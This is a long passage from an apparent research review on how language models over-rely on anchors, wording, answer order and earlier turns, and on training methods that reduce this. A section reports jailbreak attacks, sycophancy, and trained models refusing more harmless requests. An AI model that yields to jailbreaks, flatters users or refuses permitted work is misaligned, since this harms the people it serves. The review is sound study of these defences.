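Lou and Sun concluded that users should collect hints "from comprehensive angles" so that no single piece of information dominates. Their test was narrower than this advice because they put the low and high hints for the same question in one prompt, which gave the model two opposing anchors rather than varied evidence.

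Two anchors can offset each other only if they lie on opposite sides of the answer the model would give without them, so a user needs some idea of that answer to choose the anchors. She can get it by asking the question in a new context, but then she may no longer need the anchors.

Experimenters can easily make balancing look better than it is. Jhang's high and low anchors are equally far from the true value in ratio terms, because the aim was to measure their pull, not to test a remedy. Qwen3-8B followed the random anchors almost completely, so the geometric mean of its high and low answers would be close to the true value even if the model could not estimate it on its own, because the anchors are centred on it. A fair test would need anchors chosen by someone who does not know the true value, and would compare the balanced answers with the model's unanchored ones.

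Huang and colleagues also recommend "more balanced contextual signals" as a promising direction, but none of the remedies they tested includes an opposing anchor. The evidence for balancing numbers within a prompt therefore comes mainly from Lou and Sun's test of older GPT models.

Anchors can also build up over a series of cases. A university admissions officer who has just rejected several weak applicants may judge the next one more kindly, or may keep rejecting. Echterhoff and colleagues first studied such sequences in human decisions and proposed ordering cases to reduce the influence of recent ones. They then tested language models with BiasBuster, a 2024 set of tests in which models judge student applicants one after another in different orders.

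Admissions officers can't forget the last applicant on request, so changing the order of applications is one of the few ways to reduce the influence of earlier cases on human reviewers. With a language model, a developer can remove that influence completely by presenting each applicant in a new context. But the model then can't see how it treated similar applicants, and an admissions process may need that comparison. A balanced sequence preserves the comparison, though the most recent cases still have some influence.

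### Whether reasoning reduces anchoring

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning reduces anchoring. In SynAnchors, the two reasoning models were the least anchored, and the two-phase prompt helped with two-step questions. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated price negotiations in which seller models were told to exploit anchoring. Reasoning models were less susceptible there too, as Jhang notes. Lou and Sun, however, found that chain of thought was not enough.

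Huang and colleagues argue that reasoning helps because anchoring is shallow. They disrupted the internal values of Llama-3.1-8B on ten questions and restored them piece by piece to see which parts of the prompt affected the answer, and in which layers. The words that carried the anchor mattered mainly in the early layers. In their account, reasoning adds other material that dilutes this early influence. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning is consistent with this, since it mentioned the anchor less often on questions where the answer did not shift.

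Kraishan tested the idea more directly by varying the amount of reasoning. The study compared reasoning models with non-reasoning versions from the same four families, and requested reasoning limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). Each model answered every version of 30 questions ten times. The questions covered six biases, and five of the questions were about anchoring. Averaged over all six biases, reasoning models were more biased by 0.031 on the scale described above, but the difference was not significant. Anchoring did not decline reliably as models reasoned for longer.

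The requested limits did not reliably predict how much the models reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437 tokens at the lowest limit and 620 at the highest, while GPT-5.1 used about 117 at all three. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit, and their reasoning could not be switched off. Kraishan therefore analysed the tokens each model actually used, but for GPT-5.1 this only compares no reasoning with a short paragraph of reasoning.

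In another condition, the models were told to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five questions, by an average of 0.015, about a tenth of the original effect. The result narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057), and two of the seven models did not improve. With only five questions, a two-sided sign test, which counts only the direction of each change, gives *p* = 0.0625 even when all five move the same way. Kraishan contrasts this small gain with the lack of any gain from longer reasoning, but the study did not test whether the two effects differ.

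Several differences between the studies could explain their disagreement:

- **The models compared.** DeepSeek-R1 differs from GPT-4o-mini or Mistral-7B in size, training and knowledge as well as in reasoning. Kraishan's pairs are closer, and for Claude and GPT-5.1 the same model answered with reasoning on and off.
- **The biases counted.** Kraishan's main comparison averages anchoring with five other biases, most of which ran opposite to the human pattern. It could miss a benefit specific to anchoring. The least anchored of the seven models was in fact a reasoning model and the most anchored was not, although two models from different families prove little.
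- **The questions.** Most SynAnchors questions have a true answer that a model might work out from related facts. A management scenario may offer nothing to calculate, so longer reasoning has no new evidence to set against the anchor.
- **What the model reasons about.** The two-phase prompt and the instruction to restate numbers direct the model to a particular step. A higher token limit only permits more text, which may elaborate on the anchored answer.

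The third explanation seems the most useful in practice because it predicts that reasoning should help when the model can build an estimate from independent facts, and do little when the anchor is the only number available. An experiment could test this by asking the same model both kinds of question, with reasoning on and off, using the same relative anchors.

The two studies also have different findings on mentioning the anchor, but these are compatible. In SynAnchors, reasoning that mentioned the anchor was associated with more anchoring, whereas in Kraishan's study an instruction to repeat it was associated with less. A model that is already relying on a number will tend to mention it, so the mention can be a result of anchoring rather than its cause. Kraishan's instruction also asked for *every* number in the prompt, so the model would repeat any relevant figures along with the anchor.

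### From single questions to longer work

Short estimation questions are well suited to research because the experimenter controls the anchor and can also measure the model's answer without it. Experiments with them reliably show that a sentence with no evidential value can change an answer, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, where the numbers in a prompt are usually relevant.

Studies of models that grade other work come closer to a real task. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gave eight models information about earlier scores before they graded. Seven of them gave lower scores than they did without it, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet shifted most, by 0.706 points. The shift was generally smaller in a condition that framed the task as a revision without the full information about earlier scores. The two conditions differed in more than the number, however, so the study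 does not attribute the difference to the score itself. An earlier score can be good evidence of quality, but the shift is a fault when the second grading is meant to give an independent opinion.

An anchor can also distort how researchers measure a model's performance. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) examines models that look for language errors in four-sentence passages, most of which contain between three and seven errors. If the prompt mentions a number of errors, the model may report that many, and it would then score well for matching the total if researchers compared only the counts. It could reach five, for example, by finding three real errors and inventing two. Researchers would need to check which errors the model found to detect this.

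Longer tasks differ from all of these tests in where the anchor comes from. SynAnchors uses a fixed misleading number written by the experimenter. In a long coding or planning task, the model produces many of the figures and decisions itself, and later steps are supposed to depend on them. If a model sets a budget of £40,000 in its second reply, the item costs in its tenth reply should reflect that figure, even if a fresh estimate would have been £60,000. The question behind the tenth reply may have no meaningful answer without context, because it arises only from the previous nine replies.

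An index of 0.3 on trivia therefore does not mean that 30% of an early mistake will survive to the end of a project. The mistake could grow as later decisions build on it, or disappear as soon as the model runs a program that fails. To measure the mistake's effect on the project, an experimenter has to run the whole task with and without it and compare the finished work.

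## Experiments with reworded and reordered prompts

Rewording or reordering a prompt changes only how its facts are presented, so an experimenter can measure the effect without knowing the correct answer. When used to reduce over-reliance, both methods usually leave any misleading number or opinion in the prompt.

### Asking in several wordings

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write several paraphrases of the question, usually with the help of another model.
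2. Check that each paraphrase asks the same thing, and discard any that do not.
3. Put each wording to the model in a separate new context, so that no answer can influence another.
4. Combine the answers, by majority vote for a choice or by the mean or median for a number, and report how widely they spread.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, carried out the first three steps with care. Their prompts describe an event that threatens an object but poses little risk to a person or animal. In one, rain falls on a spaniel in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour, and the model must choose which to move under cover first. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of the 285 prompts once, with instructions to keep every number, physical fact and option. Two other models checked that each rewrite kept the meaning and task constraints, read as natural English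 and really changed the wording, and either model could reject it. The researchers read 50 of the 262 rewrites that passed and found no changes of meaning.

Automatic checks are not always this reliable. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, used one model to paraphrase instructions for robots and another to confirm that the meaning was the same. One of the researchers then reread 240 of the accepted paraphrases and judged that 78 (32%) changed the task. This is only one person's judgement, but some of the disagreement between wordings may come from such changes to the task.

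For the last step, *RoParQ* (2025) offers a measure of spread. It takes a model's accuracy on three paraphrases of each question, calculates the standard deviation, averages this over all questions and converts the result to a logarithm:

$$\text{consistency} = -\log_2(\text{average standard deviation})$$

An average deviation of 0.125 gives a score of 3, and a smaller deviation gives a higher score. However, the score measures only consistency, so a model that follows an anchor to the same wrong answer under all three wordings has a deviation of zero, the best possible result.

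*Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) replaces the vote with a second round, in which the model sees its answers to the paraphrases and chooses the most correct one. This lets the model compare the answers, but they are no longer in separate contexts, so each one can act as an anchor.

### How far wording moves answers

Studies from 2022 to 2024 found that reformatting a prompt, reordering its examples or paraphrasing its instructions could each change a model's accuracy by many points. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of this to crude scoring. A rule that looks for answers in a fixed form may mark a correct answer wrong because a different prompt led the model to phrase it differently. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the paper measured how closely the rankings of open-source models agreed across prompts. The average rank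 correlation was 0.30 with rule-based scoring and 0.92 when another model scored the answers.

Plain paraphrases also had small effects on overall accuracy in *Say It Another Way* (2025), which tested nine small models on two question sets. The largest change was a drop of 2.3 percentage points, for Gemma3-12B on the general-knowledge set MMLU. Several models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on that set, so they had little accuracy to lose. Overall accuracy can also hide changes to individual answers, because a paraphrase that corrects one answer and spoils another leaves the total the same.

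The largest recent analysis found more variation, but it also changed more than the wording. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, making 132,000 prompts including the originals. Qwen-plus answered them all, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores had less variation in score between versions. On the fitted line, a standard deviation of 10 points corresponds to an average score of about 83, and one of 20 points to about 72.

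Xie and colleagues call this relationship a scaling law, but part of it may be arithmetic. If ten versions of an instruction score 90 and one scores 30, the low score reduces the average to 84.5 and raises the standard deviation to about 17. Only one of their five rewriting strategies was plain paraphrase. The others added unrelated background, changed the style, made the request vaguer or inserted typing errors. Each prompt received only one answer, so the spread also includes chance variation in the answers and the scores.

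Xie and colleagues propose using a more precise prompt instead of averaging over many prompts. Their automated editor adds technical terms and explicit instructions. For coding tasks, it raised the average score from 77.2 to 83.2 and reduced the standard deviation from 13.0 to 7.7. For creative writing, it reduced the standard deviation from 9.1 to 4.3, but the average also fell, from 78.9 to 72.6. The editor can reduce variation by narrowing the task. In one example, it changes a request for a function that sorts a list into a request for QuickSort, a particular sorting method the user never asked for.

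Li, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of wording alone more strictly, using 262 matched prompts. Each of four models answered every paraphrase four times in new contexts. The table shows how often the models chose to deal with the person or animal first, even though the object faced greater damage. The four human raters never did.

| Model | Original wording (%) | Reworded (%) | Change, with 95% interval (points) |
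|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7 | 11.7 | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4 | 19.5 | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7 | 15.7 | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6 | 73.0 | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

None of the changes is statistically reliable, although the interval for Jev, a model that returns a structured choice instead of text, is too wide to rule out a large effect. The models therefore still tended to put the person or animal first after the rewording. The researchers found the same tendency in models that had received only the first stage of training, so it does not come from a misleading cue in the prompt. This shows that a model can answer consistently across wordings and still be biased.

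The study did not combine answers by vote, but its figures suggest that a majority vote over repeated answers can remove a tendency that appears in only a minority of the answers to a question. On the reworded prompts where Jev chose the person or animal at least once, it did so in about 90% of its answers, so a vote would rarely change the outcome. For DeepSeek V4 Pro the corresponding share was 38%, so a vote would often favour the object.

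### What voting over paraphrases achieves

Voting across reworded prompts helps little when the answers hardly vary with wording. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tests models on forecasting real events, found no substantial improvement from combining several prompts because the prompts already produced similar probabilities.

Li, Tan and colleagues tested the opposite case, a model that is extremely sensitive to wording. The model, OpenVLA, is a language model adapted to control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Their version had learned ten tasks in a simulator, each from one fixed sentence. The vote selects the action closest to all the others, because a robot cannot average two ways of grasping a cup.

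| Instruction the robot follows | Model calls per decision | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence used in training | 1 | 85.6 |
| One paraphrase | 1 | 47.6 |
| Vote over three paraphrases | 3 | 53.2 |
| Whichever of the three the model is most confident in | 3 | 57.6 |
| Vote over four random samples from one paraphrase | 4 | 58.0 |
| Vote over the training sentence and three paraphrases | 4 | 68.8 |

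Voting over three paraphrases recovered only 5.6 of the 38 points lost to rewording, and that gain could be due to chance. Sampling one paraphrase four times did at least as well. The researchers explain that the paraphrases share a bias, which voting does not remove. Adding the original sentence to the vote made the robot perform worse than using that sentence alone, because the inferior paraphrases outnumbered the original.

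A chat model has been trained on many phrasings of a request, so paraphrasing should hurt its performance much less. The experiment still shows that some wordings can work better than others, and that averaging good prompts with bad ones can make results worse.

Averaging may be more useful for calibrating a model's confidence than for choosing its actions. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the same kind of robot model received 20 rephrasings of each instruction. Averaging over them brought its stated confidence closer to its actual success rate, and more rephrasings generally helped. The improvement held for all three prompts used to generate the rephrasings.

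None of these comparisons contains a misleading cue, so they test dependence on wording, not over-reliance on context. One of the robot experiments comes closer, because Li, Tan and colleagues added an irrelevant mug to the scene. The mug reduced a stronger robot model's success rate from 97.2% to 88.6%. A vote over four wordings of the instruction, all with the mug still in the camera image, raised the rate to 90.0%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

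The study of people, animals and objects more directly compares rewording a cue with removing it. Li, Chen and colleagues edited reasoning in which a model had written a rule such as "living beings come before property", then let the model continue. When they replaced the rule with a neutral sentence, three Qwen models chose the person or animal less often, by 10 to 15 percentage points. Paraphrasing the rule did not produce the same reduction.

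They made a similar comparison with the models' own earlier statements about which side faced the greater risk. With these statements intact, a model called dots3-note-prev chose the side at greater risk 97.1% of the time. The rate was 91.4% after a paraphrase and 81.5% after an edit that removed the statements' direction. Rewording weakened the influence of the statements a little, then, but much less than removing their content did. (Qwen3.5-27B showed no detectable effect in this test.)

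### How independent the wordings are

Several answers are more useful than one only if their errors differ. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers gave about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. The random variation between answers was independent, as expected, but the answers all shared the model's underlying error about the quantity. A paraphrase would have to change that shared error to improve the average.

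With different models, the correlation was 0.591. By the earlier formula for correlated wordings, 30 answers with that correlation are still equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones.

Changing the prompt seems to help less than changing the model. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product descriptions for online shops. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The paper concludes that a new prompt adds little compared with a new model family. The panel did outperform every individual judge, whereas in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) the best single judge equalled or beat a panel of nine models on all three datasets.

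*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an entry to a mathematics competition in which the prompts gave each voter a different problem-solving strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, to make the voters' errors less alike. The paper calls this intuitive idea "wrong" and reports that the ability of the underlying model mattered more.

If the same model writes all the paraphrases, they may also resemble one another more than the user intends. *Prompting Luck* (Bergqvist, Nørgaard and Nelander, 2026), a master's thesis from the IT University of Copenhagen, studied a simpler request for variety. It replaced the random-number generator in a simulated slot machine with gpt-oss:20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. Each spin consisted of three numbers from 1 to 10. When the model generated about 2,000 spins in separate contexts with no description of the game,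 it produced only about 100 different combinations, and 4-9-2 came up 369 times. An ordinary random-number generator produced 862 different combinations.

A cue in the prompt can also affect supposedly random output. When the prompt described 10 as a lucky number, 10 made up 15.9% of the numbers in the separate spins, compared with an average of 1.7% in similar prompts without that description. An unrelated mention of "10 o'clock" had no such effect.

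The thesis tested numbers rather than sentences, so it supports the worry about paraphrases only indirectly. When the model produced whole games, with the earlier spins available to it, most setups gave between 587 and 695 different combinations, although the order of the numbers was still far from random. This suggests that a user might get more varied paraphrases by asking for them all in one request instead of separately. Li, Tan and colleagues went further by generating many candidates and selecting those furthest apart on a numerical measure of meaning. More varied paraphrases still do not guarantee that the answers will have independent errors.

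### Swapping two answers

Developers often use one model to judge which of two answers is better, and the judge may favour an answer because of its position. The standard remedy, described by Zheng and colleagues in 2023, is to ask twice with the answers in opposite orders. Unlike a paraphrase, this form of balanced context acts directly on the misleading cue, which is the order of the answers.

Suppose the judge's preference for answer A over answer B has log-odds of *d*, and whichever answer comes first gains a bonus of *b*. The two runs then give

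$$\text{A first: } d + b \qquad\qquad \text{B first: } d - b$$

and their average is *d*, so the position effect cancels out if it is equally strong in both orders. With *d* = 0.5 and *b* = 1.5, the judge prefers A with probability 88% when A comes first and 27% when it comes second. Averaging the log-odds gives 62%, a mild preference for A.

But many judges return only a verdict. In this example the likely verdicts are A in one order and B in the other, so a developer has to treat the result as a tie. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) follows this rule with GPT-5.1 as the judge, and counts a win only when the verdict is the same in both orders.

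Disagreements between the two orders can be very common. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges on 1,120 pairs of answers, with two calls per pair. Verdicts were inconsistent for 76.2% of pairs with Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 25.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On one set of long texts in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the same position in both orders for 78.7% of pairs. Random choice would produce a rate of 50%, so chance alone cannot explain this result. A rate of 25% is harder to interpret because some of it could be chance, and the experimenter would also need to repeat the same order to measure how much.

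A judge's overall preference for one position can understate its position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges by how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3-8B, and frontier and reasoning models generally did better. But a judge that always chose the first answer on half the questions and always the second on the rest would score zero. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-4.1-mini, which had no significant preference overall but showed a significant position effect on 24 of the 29 individual questions.

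The preferred position also varies, even for one model. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of the 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. On the summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), position affected 329 of its judgements, of which 273 favoured the second answer and 27 the first. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second answer in 794 of 908 such cases and the first in one. A developer therefore cannot measure a model's position bias on one task and subtract it on another, and has to swap the answers each time.

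Swapping doubles the number of calls, and ties further increase the number needed for each usable verdict. In *WARP* (2026), the tie rate after swapping was 46% for Claude Sonnet 4 and reached 71% for DeepSeek v3.2. At those rates, a developer needs about 3.7 and 6.9 calls, respectively, for each pair that yields a winner.

### Other orders, and cues that survive them

Order matters even when a judge sees only one answer. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges were influenced by the order of the score options in a marking guide, and by the order of the criteria when there were several. The same issue arises with examples and documents, and the number of possible orders grows quickly, reaching 120 for five documents. Rotating the list takes only five runs to put each document in each position once, but each document keeps almost the same neighbours throughout.

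In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used GPT-4o to identify changes of strategy in other models' reasoning. They randomised the order of the samples and combined several versions of the judging prompt. The versions agreed with one another at about 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the judge agreed with the majority of human raters at 0.79. They did not report how much of this agreement came from the randomisation, so the figures are better evidence for the judge's reliability than for the value of randomising.

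Reordering answers does not remove the influence of a cue contained in one of them. A judge that favours longer answers will favour the longer one in either position, which is why *Reliability without Validity* measures length bias separately. A sentence in one answer claiming that experts prefer it would also have the same influence in either position. Li, Chen and colleagues varied the option labels and the order of the criteria across their four requests to Jev, but Jev still chose the person or animal first in 79% of its decisions on the full set of 285 prompts.

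## Training on varied prompts and contexts

Rewording or reordering a prompt at answer time adds model calls to every question. A developer can instead vary prompts during training, so that the extra computation happens only once. She takes a question whose answer should not depend on some feature of the prompt, changes that feature many times, and keeps the target answer the same. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to write that target for every version of the prompt. In *reinforcement learning*, it writes its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. With both methods, the model does best when the feature doesn't influence its answer.

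The benefit depends on what the developer varies. Varying the wording can reduce *u*, the wording effect in the earlier equation. To reduce *w*, the pull of an anchor, the developer has to include misleading cues in the training examples. Voting over paraphrases leaves such cues in place.

### NVIDIA's varied instructions

On NVIDIA's internal science tests, the accuracy of early versions of Nemotron, its family of open-weight models, varied by up to 15 percentage points depending on how the prompt was phrased. In one example from NVIDIA's *Mitigating Prompt Sensitivity*, accuracy was 82% with "Select the best answer" and 74% with "Which of the following is true?" Some of these losses occurred because the scoring program rejected correct answers over their format.

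NVIDIA published its remedy in May 2026. The recipe leaves the problem itself unchanged and varies the general instruction and the format instruction around it:

1. People write five general instructions and ten format instructions, which combine into 50 starting pairs. Each format instruction comes with a search pattern that a program uses to find the answer.
2. A program picks a random value on each of six axes: sentence type, tone, strictness, verbosity, subject area and the order of the prompt's parts. These allow 3,240 combinations.
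3. A language model, Qwen3-235B, rewrites a starting pair to fit the chosen values.
4. The same model checks the result for format, coherence and quality. About 15% to 20% of the prompts fail at least one of the pass/fail checks, and the program discards them.
5. A script attaches one standard prompt to 25% of the multiple-choice questions in the training data and a random prompt from the pool to the other 75%.

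NVIDIA chose the 25/75 split by trial and error. The model did worse with the standard prompt when there was too much variety and remained sensitive to wording when there was too little. The note includes no figures for either effect.

Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026), in *NeMo Data Designer*, describe the software behind the recipe and report that it roughly halved the variation between prompts in the Nemotron 3 Nano model. They credit this figure to the model's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), whose sensitivity table covers the same four benchmarks. It gives the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts, in percentage points, after averaging eight runs of each prompt:

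| Benchmark | Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 0.42 | 0.59 | 1.91 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 0.41 | 0.31 | 1.46 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.77 | 0.51 | 1.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.38 |

This table compares finished models from three companies. To show that the recipe halves the variation, NVIDIA would have to train the same model twice, once with varied prompts and once with only the standard prompt. Nemotron's average is a little under half of GPT-OSS-20B's, which may be where the claim comes from. But it is almost the same as the average for Qwen3, which NVIDIA did not train, so there are evidently other ways to reach this stability. The 15-point swings cannot serve as the "before" figure because they are a range rather than a standard deviation and come from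 different tests.

The recipe has a safeguard against teaching the model to ignore its instructions, though it does not target misleading context. During reinforcement learning, the scoring program looks for the answer in the format the prompt requested, so the model has to follow the instruction's content while disregarding its tone.

### Training with and without a misleading cue

*Consistency training* applies the same approach to misleading cues. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of making a model treat a clean prompt and a wrapped prompt alike. The clean prompt contains only a question, and the wrapped prompt adds a cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer.

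Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, works on the model's written answers. Before training, the model answers the clean question *x*. Training then makes that answer *y* more likely when the cue *c* is present, by minimising

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x, c), \qquad y \text{ drawn from } p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the parameters before training and $\theta$ for those during it. Averaged over many samples, this loss is lowest when the probability of every answer with the cue equals its original probability without the cue. BCT therefore trains the model towards its context-free answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

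Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the values that the model computes internally while reading the prompt. Its loss is the average, over layers *l* and text positions *t*, of

$$\left\| h_{\theta,t,l}(x, c) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x) \right\|^2$$

where *h* is the list of values at one layer and position. Training on every position proved unstable, so the researchers used only the stretch of text with which both prompts end.

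To check whether matching these values would help, they first copied the values from the clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as it processed the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

The training questions came from three question sets, and the test questions from a fourth, MMLU. This table gives the share of questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, followed by its accuracy on the same questions with no suggestion, both in per cent:

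| Model | Before training | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 |

BCT improved resistance by 10 to 13 points in the four Gemma models without reducing their ordinary accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, had less room to improve, and BCT raised its resistance by 3.2 points while lowering its accuracy by 1.2. ACT lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points and raised its resistance by only 0.7, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

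The source of the target answers also affects accuracy. When the researchers trained Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, instead of on Gemini's own answers, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) compares BCT with a variant on Qwen3-8B. In the variant, a teacher sees the clean question while a student sees the same question with a user arguing for a wrong option. The training is on-policy, meaning the student learns from text it generates itself rather than from answers prepared in advance.

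### Jailbreaks and lost helpfulness

A *jailbreak* is text, such as a role-play scenario, that gets a model to fulfil a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly. Irpan and colleagues treated the jailbreak as the cue and trained models to respond to a request with a jailbreak as they would to the plain request. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT reduced the success rate of attacks from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test and from 47.2% to 8.4% on another. ACT reduced the rates less, to 52.2% and 24.0%.

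The trained Gemini also refused more harmless requests. BCT reduced the share it answered from 89.5% to 77.9% on 86 XSTest questions, which sound dangerous but are not, and from 98.1% to 73.1% on 105 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. With so few requests, the XSTest drop could be due to chance, but the drop on the jailbreak-style requests is too large for that. After ACT, Gemini still answered 95.2% of the jailbreak-style requests.

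The choice of training examples may explain the larger drop. The researchers kept only requests that the model refused without a wrapper but fulfilled with one, so every target answer was a refusal. A model can learn to produce those answers by ignoring the wrapper or by treating it as a reason to refuse. If Gemini had only learned to ignore wrappers, it should have kept answering harmless requests that contained them.

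Irpan and colleagues note that some milder training settings reduce helpfulness less. They expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would solve the problem, but they did not test this.

### Single-turn answers as the reference

In longer conversations, the misleading cue is often the model's own earlier reply. In an example from *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for the total cost of John's physical therapy and supplies the details one message at a time. Before it has all of them, the model invents insurance that covers 80% of the bill. When the user finally gives the hourly price, the model applies the invented coverage and answers $600. The correct total is $3,000, for 24 hours at $125 an hour.

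Chen and colleagues call this tendency *contextual inertia*. They examined wrong final answers to problems the models usually solved when given all the information at once. Using GPT-4o as a judge, they traced more than 70% of these errors to the models' earlier replies rather than to a new mistake in the last turn.

Their remedy uses the model's behaviour on the complete question as a reference for the conversation. They call this reference a "single-turn anchor". Unlike the anchors in the earlier sections, it pulls the model away from the misleading context.

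The researchers took 800 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and used GPT-4o to split them into pieces. In one version of the task, the user reveals the pieces one at a time. In the other, the user first gives a complete question with some wrong figures and then corrects them. The researchers kept only conversations in which the model did worse than it would have with the complete, correct question, which left 500 for the Qwen models and 600 for Llama.

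For each conversation, the model writes eight versions of the final reply. Each version *y*, made up of *n* tokens, receives the reward

$$R = V + \frac{1}{8}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x_{\text{full}}, y_{<t})\right)^{1/n}$$

*V* is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The other term measures how likely the original model would be to write this reply if it had seen only the complete question, $x_{\text{full}}$, and is calculated as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For example, token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a geometric mean of 0.71, which adds 0.09 to the reward. A reply that mentions insurance would score low on this term, because nothing in the complete question suggests it. The term is always too small to rank a wrong answer above a correct one.

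The researchers tested the trained models on mathematics and programming tasks delivered in pieces, and on mathematics tasks with corrections. Average accuracy across the three, in per cent:

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward for correctness only | With single-turn reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.9 | 42.7 | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0 | 58.1 | 65.9 | 67.6 |
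| Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 69.3 | 73.1 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.8 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning on these conversations. The single-turn reference added 1.7 to 5.3 points. It may be more useful where no program can check the answers, since training on the reference alone did about as well as training on both terms. Supervised fine-tuning helped much less. It closely resembles BCT because it puts the model's correct single-turn answer after the flawed conversation.

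Programming scores rose in all four models, although the training used only mathematics. When the researchers tested the three Qwen models on gradual delivery combined with corrections, in orders the models had not seen in training, accuracy rose by 6 to 28 points.

On complete mathematics questions, most models scored within about 2% of their original accuracy, and the largest drop was 0.9%. In a separate test with a simulated user, however, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on complete mathematics questions fell from 78.2% to 75.4%, while its accuracy in conversation rose from 44.3% to 65.4%. Its replies in those conversations also became 17% longer.

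### The risk of ignoring useful context

A model that learns to ignore a cue may make mistakes when the cue is informative. Suppose a model is 60% confident that the answer to a question is yes, and a user who is right 90% of the time on such questions says no. By Bayes' rule, the probability of yes should fall to 14%. Consistency training on users' opinions would teach the model to stay at 60%, which is a serious error here, though it would be correct if the user were guessing.

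Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much, and say that their tests were not exhaustive. Accuracy on questions with no suggestion cannot reveal this problem, because the prompt contains nothing to ignore. The test with suggestions cannot reveal it either. In that test the user always prefers a wrong answer, as in training, so a model that automatically ruled out the user's preferred answer would get a perfect score for avoiding sycophancy.

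Adding questions on which the user suggests the *correct* answer would distinguish these possibilities. A model that ignores suggestions would be as accurate on these questions as it is without suggestions, while one that tends to reject what users suggest would be less accurate. A model that uses suggestions well would become more accurate when the user has good reasons for her suggestion, and would not be swayed when she doesn't.

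*One Bias After Another* (2026) studies reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It measures how often a user's suggestion makes a reward model abandon a correct judgement and how often it helps correct a wrong one. The paper then removes the part of the model's internal values associated with agreement, which is an edit rather than consistency training. The effects were inconsistent. One reward model's rate of abandoning correct judgements fell from 36.5% to 16.0% on a set of difficult questions, but another's rose from 75.6% to 88.7% on mathematics.

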